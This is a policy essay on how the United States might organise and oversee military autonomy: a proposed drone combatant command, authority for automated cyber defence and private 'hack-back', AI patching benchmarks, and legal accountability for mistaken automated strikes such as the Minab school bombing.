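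Section 917 comes closer to an answer. The passage quoted by the Air & Space Forces Association, or AFA (2026), would give RASCOM authority over all functions relating to autonomous systems, including "operational employment through other combatant commands". This most naturally means that RASCOM would prepare the drones and a regional commander would decide how to use them. But "through" could also mean that RASCOM would direct the operation and the regional command would carry it out. Congress could remove the doubt by stating who gives the order to attack.

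The choice of organisation would also change who checks whose work. A command that bought a drone, tested it and fought with it would put one general in charge of both testing and use, which Directive 3000.09 keeps separate. That could end arguments between headquarters about whether bad testing or bad use caused a mistaken strike, but the general would then be investigating a failure they were responsible for, whatever its cause.

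### Two precedents

Congress created Special Operations Command with a law passed in 1986, partly in response to the failed hostage rescue in Iran. The command has its own budget for equipment that only special operations forces need. The services still recruit the troops and provide ordinary equipment such as standard rifles. Under the law, a regional commander commands special operations missions in that region unless the President or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise.

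This is the best model for a dedicated command that mainly supplies forces. A civilian, an assistant secretary of defense, supervises the command's administration and budget, much as the Army secretary does for the Army. If AutoWarCom gained the powers of a service, it would need an equivalent official. Otherwise, its commander would face less civilian supervision than the head of the Army.

But special operations forces are a fairly small group of selected people with distinctive missions, while drones are spreading to almost every unit. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained foreign policy, expects many drones to become part of a soldier's personal equipment. It would make little sense for a four-star headquarters to manage the small drone that an infantry squad uses to look over a hill.

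Cyber Command shows the problems that can arise when a command depends on others for its people. It began in 2010 under Strategic Command and became a full combatant command in 2018. It directs cyber operations, but the services recruit and train most of its personnel, and none of them treats cyber as its top priority. Joshua Stiefel, a former House staffer who co-chairs a commission on the problem, attributes it to force generation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls for a New*.

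In November 2025 Hegseth approved a plan to give Cyber Command three new organisations for managing talent, training and related work. The DefenseScoop opinion article *Pentagon cyber reform effort stumbles out the gate* (2026) argues that the next budget request covered only a small fraction of what the Pentagon had said it needed, and calls for a separate cyber service. General Timothy Haugh, a former head of Cyber Command, thinks the Special Operations Command model would bring faster results and could still lead to a new service later (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*). Haugh's case is weaker because Admiral Mike Rogers, an earlier head, also asked for more time nearly a decade ago, according to Lawfare.

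The order to create robotics careers may matter more to AutoWarCom than having a four-star commander. An Army sergeant who becomes an expert drone operator will probably leave or change jobs if the Army promotes only people who have led conventional units.

### The argument over a single command

The Senate committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, wants a single command to standardise how all the services use uncrewed systems in combat. The committee's staff expect the command to buy, test and integrate these systems faster than the services can separately.

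The case for common testing is strong. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong object in 5% of flights and three services each test it in 30 flights. Each service has about a 21% chance of seeing no mistakes. If they pool the 90 flights, the chance falls to about 1%. Pooling works less well if the Navy tests at sea and the Army in a forest, because a good average can hide a dangerous weakness in one place. A common database would provide some of the benefit without a new headquarters, but it would not force a reluctant service to share bad results or stop using the drone.

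A command that the Pentagon judges by how fast it fields drones should not be the only organisation testing them. The existing senior review and an independent test office would still need the power to refuse approval.

Opponents of a drone combatant command start from the idea that a drone is a tool. Autonomy Global's *A Drone Combatant Command* argues that combatant commands exist for regions, domains such as space and cyberspace, or missions such as transport, and that there is no joint Artillery Command. This argument is a useful warning, but it does not work well as a rule, because Strategic Command is built largely around one class of weapon, nuclear arms, and Special Operations Command has no domain of its own. Both commands, however, do work that other commanders cannot easily do for themselves, and it is hard to think of a mission that belongs only to drones.

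The objection about integration is more convincing. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force brigadier general, points out that the Air Force's new drones must fly with its fighters, and that the Navy's underwater drones must work alongside its submarines. Mark Loeben, a retired major general who commanded a drone unit, recalls that in the early 2010s the unit often had to coordinate with three combatant commands and the Joint Staff before it went to its own Air Force chain of command. AutoWarCom could add one more command to coordinate with. These objections are serious for a command that would control attacks or approve every purchase, but much weaker for one that would test drones and hand trained crews to regional commanders.

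Some critics have a stake in the outcome. AFA exists to promote the Air Force and the Space Force, which could lose money and influence to the new command. Its Mitchell Institute, where Cantwell works, receives money from weapons contractors, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*. The command would also develop its own interests. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, predicts it would act as a sales team for robots.

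AutoWarCom would also add a headquarters while the Pentagon is trying to remove some. In December 2025 officials considered cutting the combatant commands from 11 to eight, and Hegseth has wanted 20% fewer four-star officers. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, another research group, expects the new command to duplicate work that others already do. CSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan*, which predates AutoWarCom, explains that such duplication builds up because a senior commander helps a cause compete for money and because adding a command is easier than merging or closing one.

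Senate staff hope to avoid permanent duplication by returning force generation to the services "sometime in the future", but without a date this may never happen. Mark Cancian, a senior adviser at CSIS, prefers an organisation like the Missile Defense Agency, which has a three-star head and a large budget and develops systems before passing them to the services. He thinks it would be a very bad idea for a distant command to take over all the services' drone operations. But even the agency has found handovers difficult. In 2017 Congress told the Pentagon to transfer mature missile-defence programmes to the services, and years later the agency was still buying THAAD interceptors.

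The most defensible arrangement would combine Cancian's limits with parts of the Special Operations Command model. A central organisation would buy shared equipment, set training standards, pool test results and have the power to ground a faulty type of drone in every service. Regional commanders would control attacks, and ordinary units would keep the drones they use every day. The organisation would need a budget and legal authority more than a four-star commander. Congress could also give it an expiry date, so its leaders would have to show every few years why the services could not yet do the work themselves.

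## Automated cyber attack and defence

Cyber operations mostly take place on other people's property, whereas a drone command would operate machines that the government owns. The private sector holds the vast majority of the world's online infrastructure, as Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) notes, so an attack on a country may begin, travel and end on company computers.

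Attack and defence also use the same skills. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can either repair it or exploit it, and attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that an Anthropic model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. A government therefore has to decide whose machines the software may change, because it cannot control these tools by allowing defensive models and banning offensive ones.

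The effects of a cyber attack can cross borders within seconds. In June 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware soon reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and some Russian companies, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Code that copies itself can spread well beyond its target unless its developers build in limits.

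### Blocking, repairing and striking back

"Automated defence" can mean blocking traffic on one's own network, repairing software, or acting on someone else's machine, and each of these needs different rules.

Blocking is the easiest action to leave to a machine. A company can let its software cut off a suspicious connection in milliseconds, much as a ship's crew delegates the decision to fire in advance. A mistake mostly hurts the company and its customers, and the company can usually restore the connection.

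Repairs take longer, and a faulty repair can do more damage because a supplier may change all its customers' machines at once. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, though no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike had the authority to make the change because its customers had agreed to automatic updates, but it had not tested the update well enough.

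Acting on someone else's machine could mean copying attackers' files, deleting their tools or shutting down a server they use. Even an intrusion meant to help the machine's owner needs legal authority. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission before it removed hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers whose owners had not removed them.

### Who holds authority in the United States

| Body | Main legal basis | What it may do |
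|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command | Title 10, on the armed forces | Disrupt foreign networks and defend the Pentagon's own |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Title 50, which covers intelligence | Spy on foreign networks and oversee the security of military, intelligence and classified systems |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Title 6, on homeland security | Order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, and advise private companies |
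| FBI and Justice Department | Title 18, on crime, and court warrants | Investigate hackers, seize their servers and remove their tools |

Suppose an American operator breaks into a foreign server. Copying its files is normally intelligence work under Title 50, while wiping it in a military operation falls under Title 10, even if the operator gets in the same way. Which title applies affects who must approve the operation and which congressional committees are told about it. A covert action, in which the government hides its role, requires a written finding by the President. But in 2018 Congress established that secret military cyber operations can count as traditional military activity, which does not require a finding. An AI agent could go from copying to wiping in a second, so whoever sets its permissions must decide beforehand which it may do.

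The President has also delegated much of the decision to attack. In 2018 President Trump signed NSPM-13, a classified memorandum that let the Pentagon and Cyber Command start cyber operations without prior White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. The Biden administration reviewed the policy. Trump's second administration planned to re-examine it as part of its 2026 cyber strategy, DiMolfetta reported in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, but no revised version is public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which operations still need the President's approval, or whether a commander may let software choose the targets. Directive 3000.09 does not settle these questions because it excludes cyber capabilities.

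General Joshua Rudd heads both Cyber Command and the NSA. MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie* explains that this "dual hat" dates from 2010 and was meant to be temporary. Congress has barred a split until Cyber Command has the systems and tools to operate on its own. Rudd testified to the Senate in April 2026 that the arrangement lets him make decisions "at the speed of war".

This helps when the two organisations want different things from the same server. If the NSA is quietly reading an enemy's messages there and Cyber Command wants to shut it down, Rudd can decide at once. But neither organisation has an independent head who could take the disagreement to the Defense Secretary. The NSA began a rapid reorganisation in September, and Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that its effect on relations with Cyber Command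 was still unclear.

The Army is planning for software to take over some defensive cyber work. Its Task Force Lexington has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of AI agents, including network analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

CISA, the main civilian cyber defence agency, can give orders to other civilian agencies but generally not to the companies that run power grids and hospitals. The agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and some newer work has since gone to other bodies. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-12, expanded the NSA's authority over the security of military, intelligence and classified systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives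 reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. The Treasury houses it, with CISA and the Pentagon in supporting roles, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Britain keeps civilian cyber defence much closer to its intelligence agencies. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before (Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*). GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence also jointly run the National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive operations. Having the NCSC inside GCHQ makes it easier to turn secret intelligence into a warning for a hospital. But a company that reports a flaw to the NCSC is also telling GCHQ, which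 might want to exploit it, whereas CISA has no offensive arm.

### How well can software repair itself?

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to work for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the competition, reports that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

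The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including some that hospitals use. For each flaw, a system could submit a patch to fix it and an input that proved it existed, such as one that crashed the program. A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score.

Between them, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

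These are combined totals, so an organisation running only one system would have done worse. The $152 is the average cost of a competition task, not of a repair that somebody has checked and installed.

Reliability affected the scores more than skill at finding flaws did. The systems in second and third place stopped making progress partway through, probably because one huge program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of memory and never recovered. A hospital could not leave its defences stalled, so it would need people on call to restart them.

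Some patches passed every automatic test but were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler patching programs on the same flaws, experts rejected 38% of one program's apparently successful patches and 46% of the other's. One patch stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The two highest-scoring systems in the final did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

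*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tougher test, found a larger gap between stopping a crash and repairing a program. It gave 11 AI agents 213 repairs in which the underlying fault was not where the program crashed. The top three agents stopped the original crash more than 97% of the time. Their success rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and to about 50% when they also checked that the program still worked. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled human developers' patches, so the agents may have memorised the developers' versions.

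In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models on six complex real flaws and also found that the models rarely repaired a flaw completely. Both studies deliberately used difficult flaws, and companies have since released stronger models. But better tests are still needed, because an owner who checks only whether the crash has stopped will overestimate any model.

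The people who do the checking have become the bottleneck. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by June 2026, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. In November, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 fixes from the first seven months of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws with its models (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). GitHub and Microsoft tried sending fewer, better reports, in a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

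Even a correct patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Healthcare organisations take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors, according to an official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Writing the patch in 45 minutes does little to shorten that delay, much of which is presumably spent testing the patch and finding a time when staff can switch equipment off.

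### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI would increase the number of attacks on systems that lack the latest security fixes. In autumn 2026 the FBI issued two warnings that attackers were using AI to automate their work.

The first, on 13 November, concerned an open-source AI tool for testing security that attackers had used against organisations in many sectors, including government, defence, energy and healthcare. In some cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access in less than three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026).

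On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers were using AI to carry out several stages of an intrusion with little human involvement, and had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* also cites a New York Times report that US officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China of recent breaches at several agencies. The agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

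These reports strongly support faster blocking and repair. They give weaker support to automated counterattack, because the precautions the FBI recommends, such as restricting access to administrative services and monitoring accounts, all concern the victim's own systems. If the victim notices the intrusion early, three hours is also enough time to phone an official on duty, though not to convene a committee.

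### A hospital's server in a third country

Suppose that software defending an American power company detects an intruder approaching the controls of a substation. The software traces the traffic to a server at a hospital in a third country. The trace is correct, but the intruder has taken over the server to hide behind it, so the hospital is also a victim. The software could disable that server.

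The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Action | Who may decide | How fast | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic from the server | The power company, which can let its software do it | Under a second | The power company |
| Disconnect the server at the hospital | The hospital, after a warning from the company or a government | Minutes to days | Mainly the hospital |
| Disable it through a private firm working for the US government | Two federal officials, unless death, serious injury or a use of force is likely | Hours at best | The US government, and the firm if it exceeds its orders |
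| Disable it in a military operation | The President, or a commander with delegated authority | Minutes if a plan is ready, otherwise days | The US government |

The power company is not allowed to disable the server, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, prohibits accessing other people's computers without permission. The hospital's own country probably has a similar law. CISA can warn the hospital or its government but cannot disable the server either.

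The private firm could act under a programme that President Trump ordered on 12 August 2026. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts one official from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security in charge. They must review each operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve any operation that is "likely" to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

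If the server supports intensive care, this should rule out disabling it. But suppose there is a 10% chance that it does and a 90% chance that it only handles invoices. The officials could conclude that serious injury is not "likely" and approve the operation. The memorandum sets a lower threshold for the firm, which must alert the government if it reasonably believes that an approved operation "may" have such results. The officials should apply that lower threshold before approving any operation involving a hospital.

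A military commander would face other legal problems. Hospitals have special protection in war. In peacetime, the third country could object that neither it nor the hospital had attacked anyone, although governments disagree about when a cyber operation violates another country's sovereignty. International law accepts necessity as an excuse only if nothing else would have protected an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. That would be hard to argue when the power company could have blocked the traffic.

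The block also removes most of the time pressure. The intruder may return through another server, but disabling the hospital's server would not prevent that either. The power company's software should therefore block automatically, save the evidence and alert a person, but it should not be authorised to disable the server. Waiting would be harder to justify if the intruder were using the server to attack many organisations that could not block it in time. Even then, the hospital's internet provider might be able to stop the harmful traffic without shutting down the server.

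If someone disables the server and a patient dies, the hospital may struggle to get compensation. The August memorandum says it creates no enforceable rights against the United States. It also does not protect the contractor from civil lawsuits, according to Mondaq's *License To Hack?*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists liability for unintended damage to other people's systems among the questions the memorandum leaves open.

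### Should private firms strike back?

A victim "hacks back" by breaking into the attacker's computer. American law still prohibits companies from doing this on their own initiative. Mondaq's *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector In Offensive Cyber Operations* pointed out in March that state and foreign hacking laws add to the legal risk.

The August memorandum lets vetted American companies spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems, but only under contract and with federal approval of each operation. It did not change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) explains that government supervision distinguishes these operations from a victim striking back on its own. Two Republican congressmen have proposed going further by licensing cyber "privateers", named after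 the private ships that governments once authorised to attack enemy vessels. KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not give companies that power.

The main argument for using private firms is that they add capacity. They see many attacks before the government does and employ people the government struggles to hire, while criminals abroad often operate beyond the reach of American police. Arthur Tellis, a former Pentagon staffer, told KMUW that companies would probably be better at surveillance than at disrupting criminal groups. If so, they could gather evidence and leave most of the disruption to the government.

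Opponents say that firms will hit the wrong people. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* stresses that it is still hard to identify an attacker reliably, which is a worse problem for a firm without access to secret intelligence. Private action has harmed bystanders before. In 2013 Microsoft, with a court's permission, seized internet addresses used by the Citadel network of hijacked computers. Some belonged to security researchers who were already using them to find victims. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) describes the criticism that followed.

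A firm could also start a dispute with a foreign government by accident. The memorandum assumes that a criminal group is independent of any state unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Steptoe says that politicians in some countries protect or profit from criminal groups, including the operators of online scam centres in Southeast Asia. If an American contractor attacks such a centre, a government with a stake in it may regard this as an attack by the United States. Steptoe also warns that contractors will refine offensive skills and software that could later spread.

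These objections are strongest against privateers, who would choose when to attack and might have a financial reason to attack. Federal control answers some of the objections, since officials can compare a proposed target with secret intelligence and check that no other agency is watching it. However, the memorandum lets firms sign commercial agreements with victims and then propose operations based on the information they receive. A firm that earns more when it proposes more targets has a reason to overstate how sure it is. The two departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would lose if it broke its contract. Losing the bond might deter a small company but would do little to deter a large one.

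Government approval also takes time, so the programme may increase the number of operations without making any of them fast enough to stop an attack in progress. The number is limited too, because the two officials must both review every proposal. If firms submitted 50 a day, each official would have 12 minutes per proposal in a ten-hour day. The memorandum encourages automation to streamline the programme, which could help with paperwork but would be dangerous if it turned the officials' approval into a formality.

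The officials had until 11 October to write detailed procedures, and a classified annex governs part of them. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* concluded in August that the memorandum lacked details that would determine whether the effort worked. The programme would be easier to justify if the procedures limited firms to surveillance at first, paid them the same whether or not officials approved an attack, and set aside money for bystanders such as the hospital.

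## Who answers when an automated attack goes wrong

If an operation against a hospital's server kills a patient, the family may want a trial, compensation or an honest account of what happened, but no single institution can provide all three. A court-martial can jail an officer without compensating the family, and a government can pay compensation without admitting wrongdoing. There are four main ways to hold someone accountable for an attack, each with its own test.

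| Kind | Who answers | What the accuser must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | An individual | A criminal act and a guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | Prison or dismissal |
| State responsibility | The government whose forces attacked | The state's forces acted, and broke an international obligation | Compensation and other reparation |
| Supplier liability | A company | A defect or negligence that caused the harm, with no legal defence that blocks the claim | Damages |
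| Political and administrative oversight | Ministers, officials and commanders | No fixed test: legislators or superiors must care enough to act | Dismissal, discipline, new rules or a smaller budget |

The same attack can produce different results under these tests. After USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the US Navy court-martialled nobody, and American judges dismissed a lawsuit by victims' families. But in 1996 the US government, without admitting liability, settled a case Iran brought at the International Court of Justice and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died.

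### Command responsibility

An officer who orders a crime is guilty of that crime. Command responsibility extends to superiors who gave no such order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), a military commander is liable if all of these are true:

1. The commander had effective control over the forces involved.
2. Those forces committed a crime that the court can try.
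3. The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
4. The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop it, or to report it for prosecution.
5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* states the third condition more strictly, requiring that the commander knew or consciously disregarded clear information. The treaty applies that test only to civilian superiors, while "should have known" is enough for military commanders.

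The United States has not joined the ICC, and an American court-martial applied a test that is harder for prosecutors to meet after soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai, Vietnam, in 1968. The judge said the soldiers' company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, was responsible only if he had actually known about the killings. The court acquitted him in 1971.

A machine is not a subordinate in this legal sense. It cannot meet the second condition, because a crime requires a state of mind that the law does not recognise in a machine. A commander also cannot report a drone for prosecution. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), says that the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it assumes human subordinates, but later calls it a key way to punish commanders who deploy systems with serious, foreseeable defects.

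The two statements are easier to reconcile if the drone counts as a weapon. A commander who launches a drone knowing that it cannot tell missile launchers from farm lorries may be directly liable for an unlawful attack. That commander's superiors can then be liable under command responsibility if they should have known about the launch and did nothing.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous machine does. Andreas Matthias made the general argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

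1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so its makers and operators cannot fully predict or control it.
3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does under the rules it has learned.
4. The machine is not responsible either, so nobody is.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He assumes that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for wrongful deaths, and he considers three candidates. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and could not foresee everything it would do. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Since none of the three can fairly be blamed, Sparrow concludes that using the weapon would be wrong. He compares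 the weapon to a child soldier, who acts independently but cannot bear full responsibility.

Matthias's second premise does not describe most current weapons, whose software normally stays the same during a mission. Engineers can test that software and measure how often it is wrong. The first premise also sets too strict a condition for responsibility. A dog's owner cannot predict a particular bite, but can still be responsible for letting a dangerous dog loose in a playground.

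Sparrow's argument works best against machines with very wide discretion, the kind he had in mind. An officer who sends drones to look for launchers in one valley for two hours has set tight limits and can fairly be held responsible for the risk.

### The officer who switches it on

Governments usually say that the person who activates a weapon answers for it. In 2019 the countries at the Geneva talks agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

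Whether such a person could "have known" what the weapon would do depends partly on how many wrong attacks the mission was likely to produce. In the earlier valley example, the short mission produced an average of 0.2 wrong attacks and the wider, longer one produced three. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 18% in the short mission and 95% in the long one. An officer who orders the long mission therefore knows that the drones will almost certainly hit a lorry by mistake, even without knowing which one.

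It is unclear whether that knowledge would make the officer a war criminal. Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and 95% is arguably close enough. But artillery commanders also know that some shells will go astray, and this alone does not make them criminals. Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustifiable risk, describes the officer's conduct better.

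The officer can know only what the tests have shown. If the Air Force reported an error rate of one in 1,000 vehicles but the true rate in this valley was one in 20, the short mission would produce about ten wrong attacks instead of 0.2, and the officer could not have foreseen them. The people who ran the tests, or who sent the drones somewhere unlike the test range, would deserve more of the blame.

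When an automated attack goes wrong, the blame may not fall on the people most responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system that they barely controlled. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Accident investigators blamed the inattentive safety driver, but also found that Uber had managed safety poorly. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. An armed force could similarly punish an officer for approving a bad target in 20 seconds and ignore the general who set that pace.

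Holding the officer who activates the system responsible for the order is therefore reasonable but incomplete, because other people choose the data, tests, staffing and tempo, and criminal law seldom applies to them.

### What states and suppliers owe

State responsibility avoids much of the gap because it usually does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States ratified, makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A machine's unpredictable act should normally be attributable to the state if members of its armed forces launched the machine, though Mako argues that attribution may be difficult.

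Finding a court is a bigger problem. The United States no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Other countries' courts usually treat foreign governments as immune from claims over their forces' actions in war. American law also bars most damages claims against the government that arise from combat or events abroad. Akshaya Kumar of Human Rights Watch notes that a state that breaks the laws of war owes full reparation, but the Pentagon has tended to make *ex gratia* payments, which do not admit wrongdoing (Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*).

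Suppliers have strong protection too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot sued the manufacturer after he drowned in a crash. They argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water. The US Supreme Court held that a company is not liable for the design of military equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
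2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The company warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

This defence is harder to apply to an AI model than to a hatch, because nobody can write a precise specification for everything a trained model will do, and a government that licenses a finished commercial product may not have approved its design. But AI suppliers may not need the defence if the harm happens in combat. The Flight 655 families also sued companies that helped build Aegis, and in 1992 a federal appeals court rejected those claims because they arose from combat. A company whose targeting software contributed to a wartime death could expect to rely on the same ruling.

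### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, describes the strike as this century's deadliest American targeting error for children.

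The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by September 2016, according to Kumar. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the school as part of the base, and Central Command officers used the agency's data to set the coordinates. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

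The fault may have been widespread. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite a former agency analyst who said in a documentary that the agency was supposed to recheck developed targets every three to five years. He said analysts had repeatedly warned that records were out of date, and that managers had accepted this.

Accounts differ on the number and timing of the missiles. The Los Angeles Times reports two and Just Security three. In *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, a weapons expert consulted by Stewart and Ali thought the strikes on the school and the base were simultaneous or nearly so. But Just Security reports that after the first hit the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents, and that the next missile struck that room. A photo caption in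 Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the gap was that long, someone might have had time to see the result of the first strike and cancel the second.

### Did AI cause it?

The Minab school was on the target list because people had failed to correct a wrong label, and there is no public evidence that software mistook a picture of a school for a barracks. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, an internal American report in March blamed human error and not the technology.

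Officials involved in the Pentagon's full inquiry later gave Bloomberg a more complicated account. Central Command entered the site into the Maven Smart System with its old label, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence, though the officials did not know why. The officials concluded that some people had relied too much on its AI.

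Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding weaknesses in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven at the time but was unlikely to be the main cause, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and that a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon has declined to discuss details while the incident is under investigation.

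These statements can all be true. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI carried the error into an operation faster and left fewer chances to catch it, though it did not necessarily create the error. That explanation fits the known facts best. But the same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on an outdated map.

Better software might have helped. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some. But Central Command did not need this function, because any officer with a recent satellite image could have seen a playground.

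### Who could answer for Minab?

On 17 September a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The same article says the attackers relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

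"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Kumar cites the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Just Security applies the Rome Statute, which generally requires intent and knowledge, and concludes that a war-crimes case is unlikely to succeed on the known facts. American military lawyers usually take "wilfully" to mean deliberately. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) notes that the case for recklessness rests mainly on international tribunals, although states have the primary responsibility for trying their own soldiers.

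Even if recklessness is enough, a prosecutor would have to find one person who knew about the risk. The analyst who noticed the changes did not approve the strike, and the officers who approved it may never have seen the analyst's remarks.

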